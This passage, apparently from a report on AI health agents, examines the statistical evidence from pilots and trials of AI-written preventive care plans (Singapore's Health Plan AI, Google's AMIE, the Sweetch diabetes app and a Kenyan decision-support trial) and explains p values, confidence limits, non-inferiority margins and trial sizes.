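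| The doctor's edits | Whether she made the plan safer or more dangerous |
| Time spent, and plans waiting | Whether she rushed, and whether the clinic gave her enough time |
| Who approved the plan or set the limits | Who has to explain the decision |

The time a doctor spends reviewing a plan can be misleading. A doctor who examined the patient that morning might reasonably approve the plan in 40 seconds, while another could leave a plan open for ten minutes without reading it. If clinics punished short review times, more doctors would probably leave plans open unread. A note of what the doctor checked would be better evidence of a careful review.

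PHTI, an American institute that evaluates health technology, lists traceable decision logs among the features that should distinguish clinical-grade psychotherapy chatbots from simpler ones. A preventive agent needs to keep its logs longer than most systems do, because failing to prescribe a statin might not cause harm for ten years. The EU's six-month minimum for keeping logs would be long enough to investigate the man's collapse in the second week, but not a heart attack eight years after a faulty plan.

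Keeping health data for that long creates a privacy risk, and Singapore has promised not to store the data that Health Plan AI uses to generate a plan. One compromise would be to save the plan, the facts it was based on and the agent's version in the patient's medical record, which clinics already protect and keep for years.

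## What a small pilot study can show

Singapore tested HealthGuide@Home, which wrote diet and exercise plans, with 20 residents and 7 clinicians before offering a narrower tool to about 270,000 people. According to *Personalised health plan development using agentic AI in Singapore's national preventive care*, both groups rated the assistant above neutral on four measures of success, with p values below 0.05. The abstract also gives p values for six narrower findings.

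| Finding | p value |
|---|---|
| Most residents valued the personalisation | 0.003 |
| Most residents appreciated the level of detail | 0.0003 |
| Most residents did not express major concerns about the plans | 0.941 |
| More than half of the feedback on the personalised diet was positive | 0.110 |
| More than half of the feedback on the personalised exercise was positive | 0.003 |
| More than half of the feedback on general features was positive | 0.000006 |

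Goh and colleagues reasonably conclude from these figures that such assistants have potential in preventive programmes, but the figures are much weaker evidence that the plans are safe.

### What a p value tests

To calculate a p value, researchers start from the null hypothesis, the assumption that there is nothing to find. For the personalisation, the null hypothesis might be that residents were as likely to dislike it as to like it. The p value is the probability of getting a result at least as far from an even split as the one observed if the null hypothesis were true.

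Suppose 17 of the 20 residents liked the personalisation. If each resident's answer were a fair coin toss, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur about 3 times in 1,000, so p = 0.003. By convention, researchers call a result significant if p is below 0.05.

A small p value is a reason to doubt the null hypothesis, but it does not measure how much people liked something. A tool's average rating can be significantly above neutral even if it is only slightly above the midpoint of the scale. A rating above neutral is also easy to get, because people who agree to try a free tool and then answer questions about it tend to be polite. A leaflet with the same exercises might have been rated above neutral too.

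A large p value, such as the 0.941 for major concerns, is easier to misread. It means that the data fit the null hypothesis well, but data from 20 people fit many other hypotheses too. Its meaning also depends on which hypothesis the researchers tested, and the abstract does not state this.

A p value of 0.941 can't establish that concerns were absent, as two examples with invented counts show. Suppose the researchers tested whether more than half of residents had major concerns, and 7 of the 20 did. A one-sided test, which looks for a difference in one direction only, gives p = 0.942. This is no evidence that most residents were worried, but about a third of them were. Now suppose the researchers tested whether more than half of residents were free of major concerns, and only 7 were. The p value is again 0.942, but 13 of the 20 residents were worried. The real number of worried residents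 may have been much lower.

The number of worried residents would be more useful than the p value. If 2 out of 20 had major concerns, the 95% confidence interval for the share of similar people with such concerns would be about 1% to 32%. A resident's concerns are also a poor guide to danger. The 52-year-old man with the bad knee might object to squat jumps, but he is unlikely to worry that nobody mentioned a statin.

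The last three p values in the table have a different problem, because they are based on pieces of feedback rather than people. Suppose ten residents each make four comments, and eight residents like everything while two dislike everything. Counting people gives 8 out of 10 and p = 0.11, while counting comments gives 32 out of 40 and p = 0.0002, even though the sample is still ten people. It is unclear from the abstract whether the researchers allowed for this, so the p value of 0.000006 may exaggerate the strength of the evidence.

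The pilot also involved 14 tests, eight from two groups rating four measures and six more in the table. Even if none of the effects were real, the chance of at least one p value below 0.05 would be about even, assuming the tests were independent. A common, strict correction is to divide 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of about 0.0036. Four of the six p values in the table fall below this, so chance is a poor explanation for the residents' approval.

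### What seven clinicians can tell

The clinicians' ratings can't be as convincing, because there were only seven clinicians. The sign test, for example, counts how many people rated a tool above neutral and how many below, and compares the split with coin tosses. Seven fair coins have a 1 in 128 chance of all landing heads and the same chance of all landing tails, so even a unanimous result has a two-sided p value of 2/128, or 0.016.

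| Clinicians above neutral | Clinicians below neutral | Two-sided p value |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 0.016 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.453 |

If one of the seven participants disagrees with the rest, the result is no longer significant. The test ignores anyone who chooses neutral, so if two participants did, the p-value could be no lower than 0.063, even if the other five all agreed.

This is an illustration, since the abstract does not name the test that the researchers used. A test that also considers how far each rating is from neutral can give a significant result even if one rating is slightly below neutral. But no test can make up for having so few raters. If 65% of all doctors in Singapore would rate the assistant above neutral, seven doctors picked at random would all do so about 5% of the time (0.65⁷ ≈ 0.049). All seven clinicians could therefore approve of the assistant even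 if about a third of their colleagues would not. Clinicians who agree to try an AI assistant are also likely to be keener on AI than most.

### What no harm among 20 people would mean

The abstract gives no count of harms, so readers can't tell from it whether any resident got hurt or felt worse after following a plan. But suppose the researchers had carefully checked all 20 residents and found that none had been harmed.

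If each person has a probability p of being harmed, the probability that one person escapes harm is 1 − p. The probability that n people all escape, if what happens to one doesn't affect the others, is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate of harm that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is usually taken to be the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If a pilot study of 20 people finds no harm, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the harm rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or 13.9%. A plan that harmed one user in eight would harm nobody in a group of 20 about 7% of the time, so the study could not rule out that rate at the 95% confidence level.

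A shortcut called the rule of three gives nearly the same answer. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np ≈ 3. The upper limit on the rate of harm, p, is therefore about 3/n, where n is the number of people studied. For 20 people the shortcut gives 15%, which is slightly too high because p isn't very small.

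| People studied, none harmed | Highest rate of harm still plausible | Chance of seeing no harm if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 98% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 90% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 74% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

To rule out a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, researchers need to observe about 3,000 people if no one is harmed, or about 4,700 if one person is. At that rate, 270 people would be harmed if all 270,000 people eligible for Singapore's tool used it. A pilot with 20 people would have a 98% chance of recording no harm at the same rate.

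The rule also assumes that somebody would notice every harm, which is likely for a fall during a workout but not for a missed screening test.

### AMIE with real patients

The Boston study, in which Google's AMIE interviewed patients before urgent care appointments, was a larger and more closely watched pilot. Brodeur and colleagues ran it at one clinic as a single-arm study, meaning it had no comparison group. The physicians who watched the chats never had to stop one under the four criteria set in advance.

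Reports of the study refer to both 100 and 98 patients because 100 completed a chat and 98 of them attended their appointment. The other two missed it because one was outside the state and the other had recovered. The right number for diagnoses is 98, since Brodeur and colleagues compared AMIE's suggestions with what happened at and after the appointment. The right number for safety stops is 100, since a physician watched all 100 chats. The choice barely changes the highest plausible rate of stops, which is 2.95% with 100 patients and 3.01% with 98.

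Counting only completed chats could hide those that a physician stopped, but it didn't in this study. Of the 114 patients who began a chat, 14 did not finish, and Brodeur and colleagues give a reason for each. Seven had technical problems or departed from the study's procedures, the system failed for five, and two turned out during the chat to belong to groups the study excluded.

A rate of 3% would still matter. The clinic had 1,452 urgent care visits scheduled during the study period. If AMIE had interviewed all of those patients, at that rate a physician would have needed to stop about 43 chats. The real rate may be far lower, but a study of 100 patients is too small to show that.

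An uninterrupted chat can still contain errors. In the version of the study released in March 2026, Brodeur and colleagues describe three occasions when the supervising physician added something. One physician asked about symptoms and ruled out an emergency. Another explained when to seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE, which had described a patient's past operation as upcoming.

The count rose from three in the version that The Lancet published in October, though it is unclear why. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* reports one hallucination (an invented statement) and clinical clarifications in five cases. Digital Trends' *A clinical study with Google’s special chatbot shows a strong future* describes the five as chats in which physicians added missing clinical information. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98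 real patients* (2026) puts the total at "as many as six", presumably because the invented statement could have come from one of the same five chats.

If physicians corrected or added to 6 of 98 chats, the rate was about 6%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 13%. For a health service choosing a form of oversight, this figure is more informative than the absence of stops because it shows how often a physician found something worth changing. Libnanews' *AMIE* says that removing the physician would change the conditions that produced the result. Patients in this study left with the corrected version, so the study can't show what would have happened if nobody had spoken to them.

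Some effects also became apparent only after the chat. TechTarget reports that one clinician thought a patient had grown more anxious because AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system. Severe distress was a reason to stop a chat, but a patient who is calm during the chat can become distressed later.

One large p value in the study is easy to misread. Physicians who were not told which plans came from AMIE rated the safety of its plans and the clinicians' plans, and the comparison had a p value of 1.0. Brodeur and colleagues describe the two sets of plans as similar in safety. But they corrected their p values for making five comparisons, which meant multiplying each value by five and capping it at 1. If the 1.0 includes this correction, the original value could have been anything from 0.2 upwards.

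To show that two sets of plans are equally safe, researchers must first decide how large a difference would matter, then collect enough data to rule out a difference of that size. Google's own account, *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, 2026), is more careful about benefit. It acknowledges that without controlled comparisons, the study can't support numerical claims about how much AMIE improves on a clinic's usual way of working.

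### Why later users may fare differently

The 3% limit applies only to patients and conditions like those in the study. About 140 patients agreed to take part, roughly one for every ten urgent care visits. Participants had to speak English, use the clinic's online portal and own a laptop or desktop computer. The clinic had already screened out emergencies, and the study excluded pregnancy and mental health complaints. People over 60 made more than half of the clinic's urgent care visits, but only 39% of participants said they were 50 or older.

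People who volunteer to test a preventive agent, such as an exercise planner, probably enjoy exercise more than most and may know their own limits better. A national programme also has to reach people who dislike exercise, struggle with apps or misjudge their fitness, and their results could be worse than the volunteers'.

Pilots usually have short follow-up. The eight weeks in the Boston study suited urgent complaints. For an exercise plan, eight weeks of follow-up might reveal a sprained ankle, but it would not show whether the user is still exercising a year later.

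Satisfaction is the easiest thing to measure in a short pilot, but a satisfaction rate can mislead because of which cases it counts as well as what it measures. In the Boston study, clinicians returned surveys for 60 of the 98 appointments and had read AMIE's summary in 44 of those. They reported that it helped them prepare in 33 of the 44, which is 75% of that group but only about a third of all appointments. In the appointments outside that group, some clinicians may have found the summary helpful without returning a survey, while others never saw it.

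People who build a system often help evaluate it. Alphabet funded the AMIE study, and many of its authors worked for Google. Two physicians on the team helped establish each patient's final diagnosis without seeing AMIE's answers, then graded those answers against that diagnosis. One of them was a visiting researcher at Google for part of the study.

The team tried to hide which plans came from AMIE when other physicians compared them with the clinicians' plans. Those physicians guessed the source in 84% of cases and were right in 59% of all cases, so about 70% of their guesses were correct. Random guessing would have given about 50%, so the disguise was good but not perfect. In Singapore, the people who wrote up the pilot came from the health ministry and its agencies, according to The Straits Times, and those agencies also developed the tool. A team that tests its own tool may report honestly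 and still choose questions that the tool is likely to do well on.

People can also behave differently when they know they are being supervised, which researchers call the Hawthorne effect. AMIE's patients knew that a physician was following their chat, though they couldn't see her. Brodeur and colleagues think this probably discouraged them from challenging AMIE with things they had read online. Such challenges can make language models less safe. Someone using an exercise planner alone at home isn't being watched, and may keep changing his answers until he gets the plan he wants.

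Finally, the system that a pilot tests may not be the one that people later use. After 50 chats, the Boston team replaced AMIE's underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because responses were slow. They expected little loss of quality, which is plausible, but the study was not designed to check this. If the two versions count as separate systems with about 50 chats each, the highest plausible rate of stops is nearly 6% for each. HealthGuide@Home changed more before its release as Health Plan AI, which had fewer functions and different rules about who could use it.

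### What pilots do well

A good pilot exposes problems that would affect a larger study while they are still easy to fix. Brodeur and colleagues began with ten patients, then paused recruitment until staff had read every transcript and checked that the supervision worked. They then continued without changing the protocol. The pilot was a sensible test of whether a physician on a video call could follow a chat and step in, but it was too small to test how safe AMIE was. Even if none of the ten patients had needed a safety stop, that result would be compatible with a safety-stop rate as high as 26%.

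The full study had several practical problems. About 7% of enrolled patients could not finish because of trouble with their devices, even though the study had excluded people without a computer. Older patients often needed a long time to type and to list their medicines. Clinicians had no chance to read the summary before 16 of the 60 appointments for which they returned surveys, partly because staff had to email it. Two of the patients who began a chat wanted to discuss something other than the complaint they had booked for, which put them in groups that the study excluded. An agent that relies on the booked complaint to decide which patients it may talk to would have the same problem.

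DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline published in 2022, covers early clinical studies of AI systems that support decisions. Under the guideline, researchers should describe the intended users and how the system fitted into their work, and report errors, malfunctions and any harm to patients. They should also report how easy the system was to use, how far users followed its advice, and any changes to the system during the study. The change from one Gemini model to another after 50 chats is the kind of detail they should include.

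The CONSORT guidelines set out how to report randomised trials, and a 2016 extension covers pilot and feasibility trials. It says that a pilot should aim to find out whether a larger trial is workable, and that researchers should explain their choice of sample size and report any criteria they set in advance for going ahead with the larger trial. It discourages using a pilot to test whether a treatment works, because pilots are usually too small. Neither the Singapore pilot nor the Boston study randomised anyone, so the extension was not written for them, but most of this advice applies to them equally well.

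Before piloting an exercise planner, researchers might decide to continue after the pilot only if at least 80% of users complete a plan, a physiotherapist finds no dangerous exercise in any of 200 plans, and at least half of users do two sessions in the first week. Twenty residents are enough to show that the sign-up page confuses people. If a quarter of users would misunderstand a question about injuries, a group of 20 will almost certainly include at least one of them, and an interviewer could learn why. The team can then rewrite the question, which is more useful at this stage than calculating a p value.

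A team could report every item in the DECIDE-AI guideline for a pilot study of 20 residents and still be unable to rule out harm to one user in eight. But readers would know what had gone wrong and could judge whether the next version was likely to have the same fault.

### From 20 residents to 270,000

The Singapore pilot justified further work on the assistant. Residents mostly liked it, which is useful to know before spending public money on a national tool. Synapxe told The Straits Times that it was using the findings to guide improvements to Healthier SG, which is a reasonable use of a study this size.

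In the pilot, feedback was significantly positive on exercise (p = 0.003) but not on diet (p = 0.110). This does not show that residents preferred the exercise plans, because one result can be significant and another not even when the difference between them is small. The researchers would have had to compare the two directly. Health Plan AI leaves out diet plans, but the agencies have not given the diet result as their reason. The better reason is that a wrong diet can harm someone in ways that both the person and a busy reviewer would miss.

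The pilot could not show that the plans are safe for 270,000 people, and it had too few participants to show whether the tool's limits work. If 1 user in 50 wrongly declares that he is ready for physical activity, there is about a two in three chance that a group of 20 would include no such users, while a population of 270,000 would include about 5,400.

The tool's narrow scope, rather than the pilot, has to justify the wider release. Its exercises come from official material, it excludes people with chronic conditions, and healthy adults already take exercise advice from less careful sources. These facts made the release defensible. A pilot of 20 residents would have been far too little evidence for the ministry to release the original assistant, which offered diet plans and included users with diabetes.

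The wider release is also a trial, and it could provide the safety evidence that the pilot could not. About 270,000 people are eligible, according to The Straits Times, so reaching 3,000 users would require just over 1% of them to take part. If the agencies contacted 3,000 randomly chosen users and found that none had been seriously injured while following a plan, the true rate of such injuries would probably be below 1 in 1,000. If they found one such injury, the rate could be as high as about 1 in 630.

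The agencies would have to follow up with people who didn't reply, because someone who got hurt may have deleted the app. They would also need a comparison with people who exercised without the tool, since some middle-aged people injure themselves every month regardless of the advice they follow. High usage and good feedback, two of the three indicators Synapxe is monitoring, would mostly repeat the pilot's finding that people like the tool. Before looking at the results, the ministry should decide how many serious injuries would make it withdraw the tool.

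## Do AI-written plans improve health?

A preventive plan improves health only if it is sound, people follow it, their new habits last, those habits lower their risk, and the lower risk prevents disease in some of them. A good walking plan won't improve the 52-year-old man's health if he gives up after two weeks.

Fewer people benefit from AI-written plans at each step between writing a plan and improving health. Suppose an agent writes walking plans for 1,000 people whose ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke is 6%, and 900 of the plans are sound. If half of those 900 people follow their plans, and half of the followers are still walking a year later, 225 people remain. If walking lowers their ten-year risk to 5%, about 2 of them avoid a heart attack or stroke.

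Raising the share of sound plans from 90% to 99% would increase the 225 to about 248. Helping three-quarters of the people who follow their plans to keep going, instead of half, would increase it to about 338. Clinicians who review drafts mainly affect whether plans are sound, so their review can add little benefit when most plans already are. It may still be worthwhile for the harm it prevents, which these figures leave out.

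Few trials last long enough to count cases of disease, so researchers usually measure a surrogate outcome instead, such as weight or weekly activity. A surrogate can mislead if the change doesn't last or has little effect on the disease.

### An app against human coaches

The most direct evidence on prevention comes from a trial in people with prediabetes, whose blood sugar is above normal but below the diabetic range. Doctors check for prediabetes with HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the past two to three months. A result from 5.7% to 6.4% indicates prediabetes, and 6.5% or more indicates diabetes.

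*An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program* (Mathioudakis, Lalani and colleagues, 2025) randomised 368 adults with prediabetes who were overweight or obese. Their median age was 58, and 71% were women. The researchers referred half of them to Sweetch, an app that comes with a wireless scale and has no human coach. The other half were referred to a programme in which trained coaches held 16 weekly group sessions by video, then met participants every few weeks for the rest of the year. The researchers did not press either group to take part.

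According to the trial's protocol, *Effectiveness of artificial intelligence vs. human coaching in diabetes prevention* (Abusamaan, Ballreich and colleagues, 2024), Sweetch collects data such as weight, movement, location and calendar entries. It uses them to decide which prompt to send and when, then learns from whether the user acts on it. Sweetch does not use a language model, as Shaywitz (2025) points out in *The Outsized Significance of A New Study of AI in Diabetes Prevention*. The trial is therefore evidence about automated coaching, and only indirectly about care plans that a language model writes.

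Participants succeeded if their HbA1c stayed below 6.5% throughout and they met at least one of these targets at 12 months:

- They had lost at least 5% of their weight.
- They had lost at least 4% of their weight and did at least 150 minutes of physical activity a week.
- Their HbA1c had fallen by at least 0.2 percentage points.

The table combines the main result with figures for each target from the review *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk*.

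| Result | App | Human coaches |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded overall | 58 of 183 (31.7%) | 59 of 185 (31.9%) |
| Lost at least 5% of weight | 16.9% | 20.0% |
| Lost at least 4% and met the activity target | 12.6% | 12.4% |
| Lowered HbA1c enough, among those with a prediabetic result at the start | 26.9% | 26.9% |
| Started the programme | 93.4% | 82.7% |
| Completed the programme | 63.9% | 50.3% |

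Shaywitz notes that the app reached more people, but the coaches did slightly better with those they reached. Assuming everyone who succeeded had started their programme, about 39% of starters succeeded with coaches and about 34% with the app. This difference doesn't prove the coaches were better, since people who attend weekly meetings may be more motivated than people who open an app. A health service should care more about the overall rates, which include people who never started.

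### What non-inferiority means

Mathioudakis and colleagues ran a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new treatment is no more than slightly less effective than an established one. Researchers choose a margin, the largest loss of benefit they would accept, and calculate a confidence interval for the difference between the groups. The new treatment passes if every loss in the interval is smaller than the margin.

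The noninferiority margin was 15 percentage points. The app's success rate was 0.2 points lower than the coaches' rate, and the one-sided 95% confidence interval excluded a shortfall of more than 8.2 points, so the app was noninferior to the coaches.

A margin of 15 points is generous. The coaches' success rate was 31.9%, so an app with a rate of about 17% would be within the margin despite losing nearly half of the successes. Abusamaan and colleagues expected a rate of 30–40% but calculated the trial's size using 50%, the rate that requires the most people. At 50%, a loss of 15 points would be less than a third of the successes. The app did better than the margin required, and even a loss of 8.2 points would be only about a quarter of the coaches' successes. Testing a margin of 5 points under the same assumptions would have required about 1,240 people with results in each group instead of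 138.

Non-inferiority trials also have a weakness that ordinary trials lack, because anything that makes the two groups more alike helps the new treatment pass. If nobody had followed either programme, both groups would have done equally badly and the app would probably have passed. About half of the people referred to coaches did not complete their programme. Still, automated systems can fail such comparisons, and I.M. Matters (2024) reports a weight-loss trial in which a wireless feedback system was inferior to the same system with added coaching.

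Everyone in the diabetes trial was offered a programme, so it can't show how many of the 32% would have succeeded without one, though some probably would have. In an earlier trial of Alive-PD, an automated programme, people who received usual care lowered their HbA1c by an average of 0.18 points in six months, according to *Artificial intelligence in prediabetes care*. That is close to the 0.2-point drop that counted as success in the diabetes trial, and up to 35 of the app's 58 successes met that target. People often join such trials after a high reading, and their next reading tends to be lower whatever they do.

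The case that both programmes helped therefore depends on older trials. In the original Diabetes Prevention Program, intensive coaching reduced new cases of diabetes by 58% over three years compared with a placebo. Shaywitz says later versions have usually achieved about half that effect. Abusamaan and colleagues cite a combined analysis of 16 studies in which such programmes reduced new cases by 41% compared with usual care. If the coaches in this trial were similarly effective, the app probably helped too. This inference is reasonable, but a third group with no programme would have tested it directly.

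Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Powered Diabetes Prevention Program Shows Similar Benefits to Those Led by People* (2025) claims that the app "reduced the risk of diabetes" about as much as human-led programmes. This claim goes beyond the evidence, because the main outcome was a set of surrogate measures and there was no untreated group. Patient Care Online's *AI-Powered Diabetes Prevention Program Intervention Matches Human Coaching in Landmark Trial* lists the surrogate measures among the limitations the researchers acknowledged, along with the participants' motivation and high activity levels at the start.

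### What the AI contributed

Even if the app worked, its AI may not have been the reason. *User Engagement and Feature Preferences in an AI-Powered mHealth Intervention* (Lalani, Siew and colleagues, 2026) analysed 151 people from the app group. Half of them opened the app on no more than 98 of about 330 days, and use declined over the year. In a survey of 128 of them, 50% agreed that the digital scale had helped them reach their goals, but 29% said the same of the prompts, which were the main use of AI. A scale and a graph of the user's weight might have produced much of the benefit.

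The odds of success were 2.6 times as high for the third of participants who used the app most as for the third who used it least. Lalani and colleagues caution that motivated people may use an app more and lose more weight, or that early weight loss may have encouraged people to keep using it. EMJ's *AI Unsatisfying for Diabetes Prevention Coaching* describes related research in which patients still valued human connection.

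Of the disputed approaches to supervision, the trial comes closest to testing limits set in advance. No clinician approved the prompts, but the researchers screened for possible heart problems with a questionnaire and excluded people who had unstable heart disease or whose primary care clinician thought a medical condition would hinder moderate activity. Health Plan AI relies much more on what users declare, so the trial is better evidence for a stricter version of Singapore's approach than for the current one.

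### Language models in ordinary clinics

A trial in Kenya shows that better plans can fail to produce a measurable benefit. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) studied AI Consult, a tool based on GPT-4o that comments on a clinician's notes during a visit. The AI checks the clinician's work, which is the reverse of prior approval.

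This cluster-randomised trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics. The researchers randomised 103 clinical officers, who provide much of Kenya's primary care, and each officer's patients went into the same group as the officer. They randomised officers instead of individual patients because a clinician who had learned something from the AI's advice for one patient could hardly ignore it when treating the next.

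Independent experts reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds that they judged the treatment plan appropriate were 1.7 times as high when clinicians had the AI tool. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not. The groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimated odds of failure were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), but the difference was not statistically significant. The results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more.

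This may be partly because clinicians often didn't follow the advice. Experts rated 92% of a sample of 1,000 urgent alerts as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed only 19.5% of them. Most patients also had short-term infections, and many people recover from these whatever the plan. An earlier study at the same network, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), covered 39,849 visits and found no significant difference in how patients said they had fared.

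The Kenyan trial provides little evidence about prevention because it excluded adults and children who came for planned wellness visits. It measured some preventive steps but found no benefit. Clinicians newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of adults with AI and 5.5% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. They classed 50% of adults as at risk of diabetes with AI and 54% without it. Agweyu and colleagues think this may be because the AI identified some who already had the disease. In both groups, only about 1 in 20 of the people at risk got a diabetes test, so even an AI that identified risk perfectly wouldn't prevent much diabetes in such a clinic.

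### Preparing patients for appointments

*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested a Google agent that helps people prepare for a doctor's appointment. The agent asks about their health, explains what is likely to happen, suggests questions and writes a summary. The control group used a chatbot built on the same model with only minimal instructions. The analysis covered 866 conversations with 802 American adults, and about a fifth of the conversations were about yearly wellness exams.

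| Positive ratings | Agent | Plain chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians rated every step medically safe | 93.7% | 96.4% |
| Clinicians rated every step appropriate | 93.7% | 91.6% |
| Clinicians rated every step comprehensive | 67.2% | 50.6% |
| Patients felt prepared | 73.8% | 57.0% |

The difference in safety was not statistically significant, but clinicians reviewed only 189 conversations with the agent and 83 with the chatbot. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from the agent being about 3 points better to 8 points worse, so the agent would have failed a non-inferiority test with a 5-point margin.

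The safety ratings also covered only conversations that patients finished, and about 42% ended early. The ratings would therefore exclude anyone who left because the agent said something alarming. Google randomised 5,960 people, most of whom never used the tool, so the people analysed may have differed between the groups. For instance, 35% of the agent's conversations were about specialist appointments, compared with 23% of the chatbot's.

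Two weeks later, only 59 people reported seeing a clinician and described the visit. About 72% of those who had used the agent raised the topics they had prepared, compared with 69% of those who had used the chatbot. The study did not measure whether people who prepared for a wellness exam then got the screening tests they were due for.

Google has also planned a larger test, a randomised study with Included Health, an American healthcare provider. It will compare conversational AI with standard practice in virtual care, using patients from across the United States. The study was awaiting ethics approval when Schaekermann and Chen (2026) announced it in February 2026 in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*. People usually seek virtual care because something is wrong, so the results may apply more to consultations than to plans for people who feel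 well.

### Trials of automated coaching

Several other trials have tested automated advice on diet or activity, though most did not use language models. In Alive-PD, algorithms set weekly goals and gave feedback by email, web and phone. Unlike the Sweetch trial, this one had a group with no structured digital coaching, so it shows that the programme itself had some benefit. But the benefit was small, as HbA1c fell by 0.26 percentage points with the programme and by 0.18 with usual care.

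Ben-Yacov and colleagues randomised 225 adults with prediabetes to a Mediterranean diet or to a diet based on an algorithm's predictions of how their blood sugar would respond to particular meals. After six months, HbA1c had fallen by 0.16 points with the personalised diet and 0.08 with the Mediterranean one. The review *Applications of artificial intelligence in personalized nutrition interventions* warns that the personalised group also used a glucose monitor linked to an app, so the difference can't be attributed to the algorithm alone.

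Trials of generative AI coaches are at an earlier stage. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Shaping the Doctor–Patient Relationship* lists a 2025 pilot by Oh and colleagues of 36 people, in which those who kept using a chatbot were more active than the control group. *MoveMentor* (Vandelanotte, Trost and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for a randomised trial of a digital assistant meant to increase adults' physical activity. The review *Artificial Intelligence as a Personal Coach* finds mixed results for AI coaching, with somewhat more consistent short-term benefits for health behaviour. One study in that review analysed how 38 students talked to a language-model coach across 4,352 messages, but this analysis doesn't show whether the students changed their habits.

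The next table shows how far along the chain the main trials went.

| Trial | Compared with | Follow-up | Furthest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathioudakis and colleagues | Human coaches | 12 months | Surrogates for diabetes risk |
| Alive-PD | Usual care | 6 months | Surrogates for diabetes risk |
| Ben-Yacov and colleagues | Mediterranean diet | 12 months | Surrogates for diabetes risk |
| Agweyu and colleagues | Clinicians without AI | 14 days | Treatment failure, mostly in people already ill |
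| Tan and colleagues | Plain chatbot | 14 days | Whether patients used what they had prepared |

None of these trials was designed to test whether AI-written plans prevent disease. Ardic finds that few studies have followed clinical AI agents in routine practice.

### How many people a trial needs

Suppose 30% of people meet an activity target without an agent, and researchers want to know whether an agent raises the share to 35%. By convention they might accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if the agent makes no difference, and want an 80% chance of a significant result if the rise is real (80% power). The number of people needed in each group is approximately

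n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The value 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power, and p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. With rates of 0.30 and 0.35, n is about 1,375 per group, or 2,750 people in total. If a quarter of participants drop out, as Abusamaan and colleagues allowed for, the researchers must recruit nearly 3,700.

The difference between the rates is squared, so halving it roughly quadruples the size of the trial. The table uses invented but plausible rates.

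| Outcome | Without the agent | With the agent | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets the activity target | 30% | 40% | About 355 |
| Meets the activity target | 30% | 35% | About 1,375 |
| Develops diabetes within three years, starting with prediabetes | 10% | 8% | About 3,200 |
| Has a heart attack or stroke within five years | 3% | 2.7% | About 48,000 |

A trial that counts heart attacks has to be so large because few people have one in five years and a plan would prevent only some of them. Poor adherence increases the number of people needed. If only half the people follow their plans, and only they benefit, the five-year rate falls from 3% to 2.85% instead of 2.7%, and the trial needs about 198,000 people per group. The trial would have too few people even if everyone eligible for Health Plan AI took part.

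Agweyu and colleagues faced the same difficulty and decided not to extend their trial, because they estimated that detecting modest differences in rare events such as deaths and hospital stays would need more than 100,000 patients. Even a trial of the activity target would need 2,750 people. A Spanish trial of a chatbot for smokers, listed in *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, recruited 513 people from 34 primary care centres. At that rate, recruiting 2,750 would require about 180 centres.

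Diabetes is a more realistic target for a trial than heart disease. If an agent matched the 41% reduction in new diabetes cases from earlier lifestyle programmes, a trial could detect the fall from 10% to 5.9% by following about 680 people per group for three years.

### Testing the agent and its oversight together

The trials so far compare an AI tool with an alternative, so they can't show how clinicians should supervise it. A health service could run four studies in sequence to learn both this and whether AI-written plans improve health.

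It would begin with silent running, like the shadow mode that Kaiser Permanente plans for ADVOCATE's agents. The agent would draft plans that nobody acts on, and independent clinicians would check them for errors and omissions. If 50 of 1,000 drafts are seriously wrong, the true rate is probably between about 4% and 6.5%. Silent running tests only the quality of the drafts, not whether the plans improve health.

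During supervised use, a clinician would approve every plan before the patient saw it. The health service would plant faults in plans to measure how many errors the clinician caught, and would record how long each review took and how many patients started their plans. If reviewers caught few of the faults, the service should redesign the review before comparing it with anything else.

The third study would randomly assign people to different forms of oversight. One group would get plans approved by a clinician, another would get plans from an agent working within preset limits, and a third would get ordinary advice with no agent, a comparison the diabetes trial lacked. Supporters of relaxing review in stages could add a fourth group, in which clinicians would check every plan until the agent reached a pass mark and only a sample after that.

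With about 1,500 people in each of the first three groups, the study could detect whether approval reduces the share of seriously faulty plans from 5% to 3%, if the clinicians judging the plans don't know which group each plan came from. It could also detect a five-point rise in the share of people who meet the activity target. If about 35% meet the target with approved plans, 1,500 people per group would be enough to test whether using limits set in advance instead lowers that share by less than 5 points. If a quarter of participants drop out, the study would need to enrol about 6,000 people, or just over 2% of those eligible for Singapore's tool.

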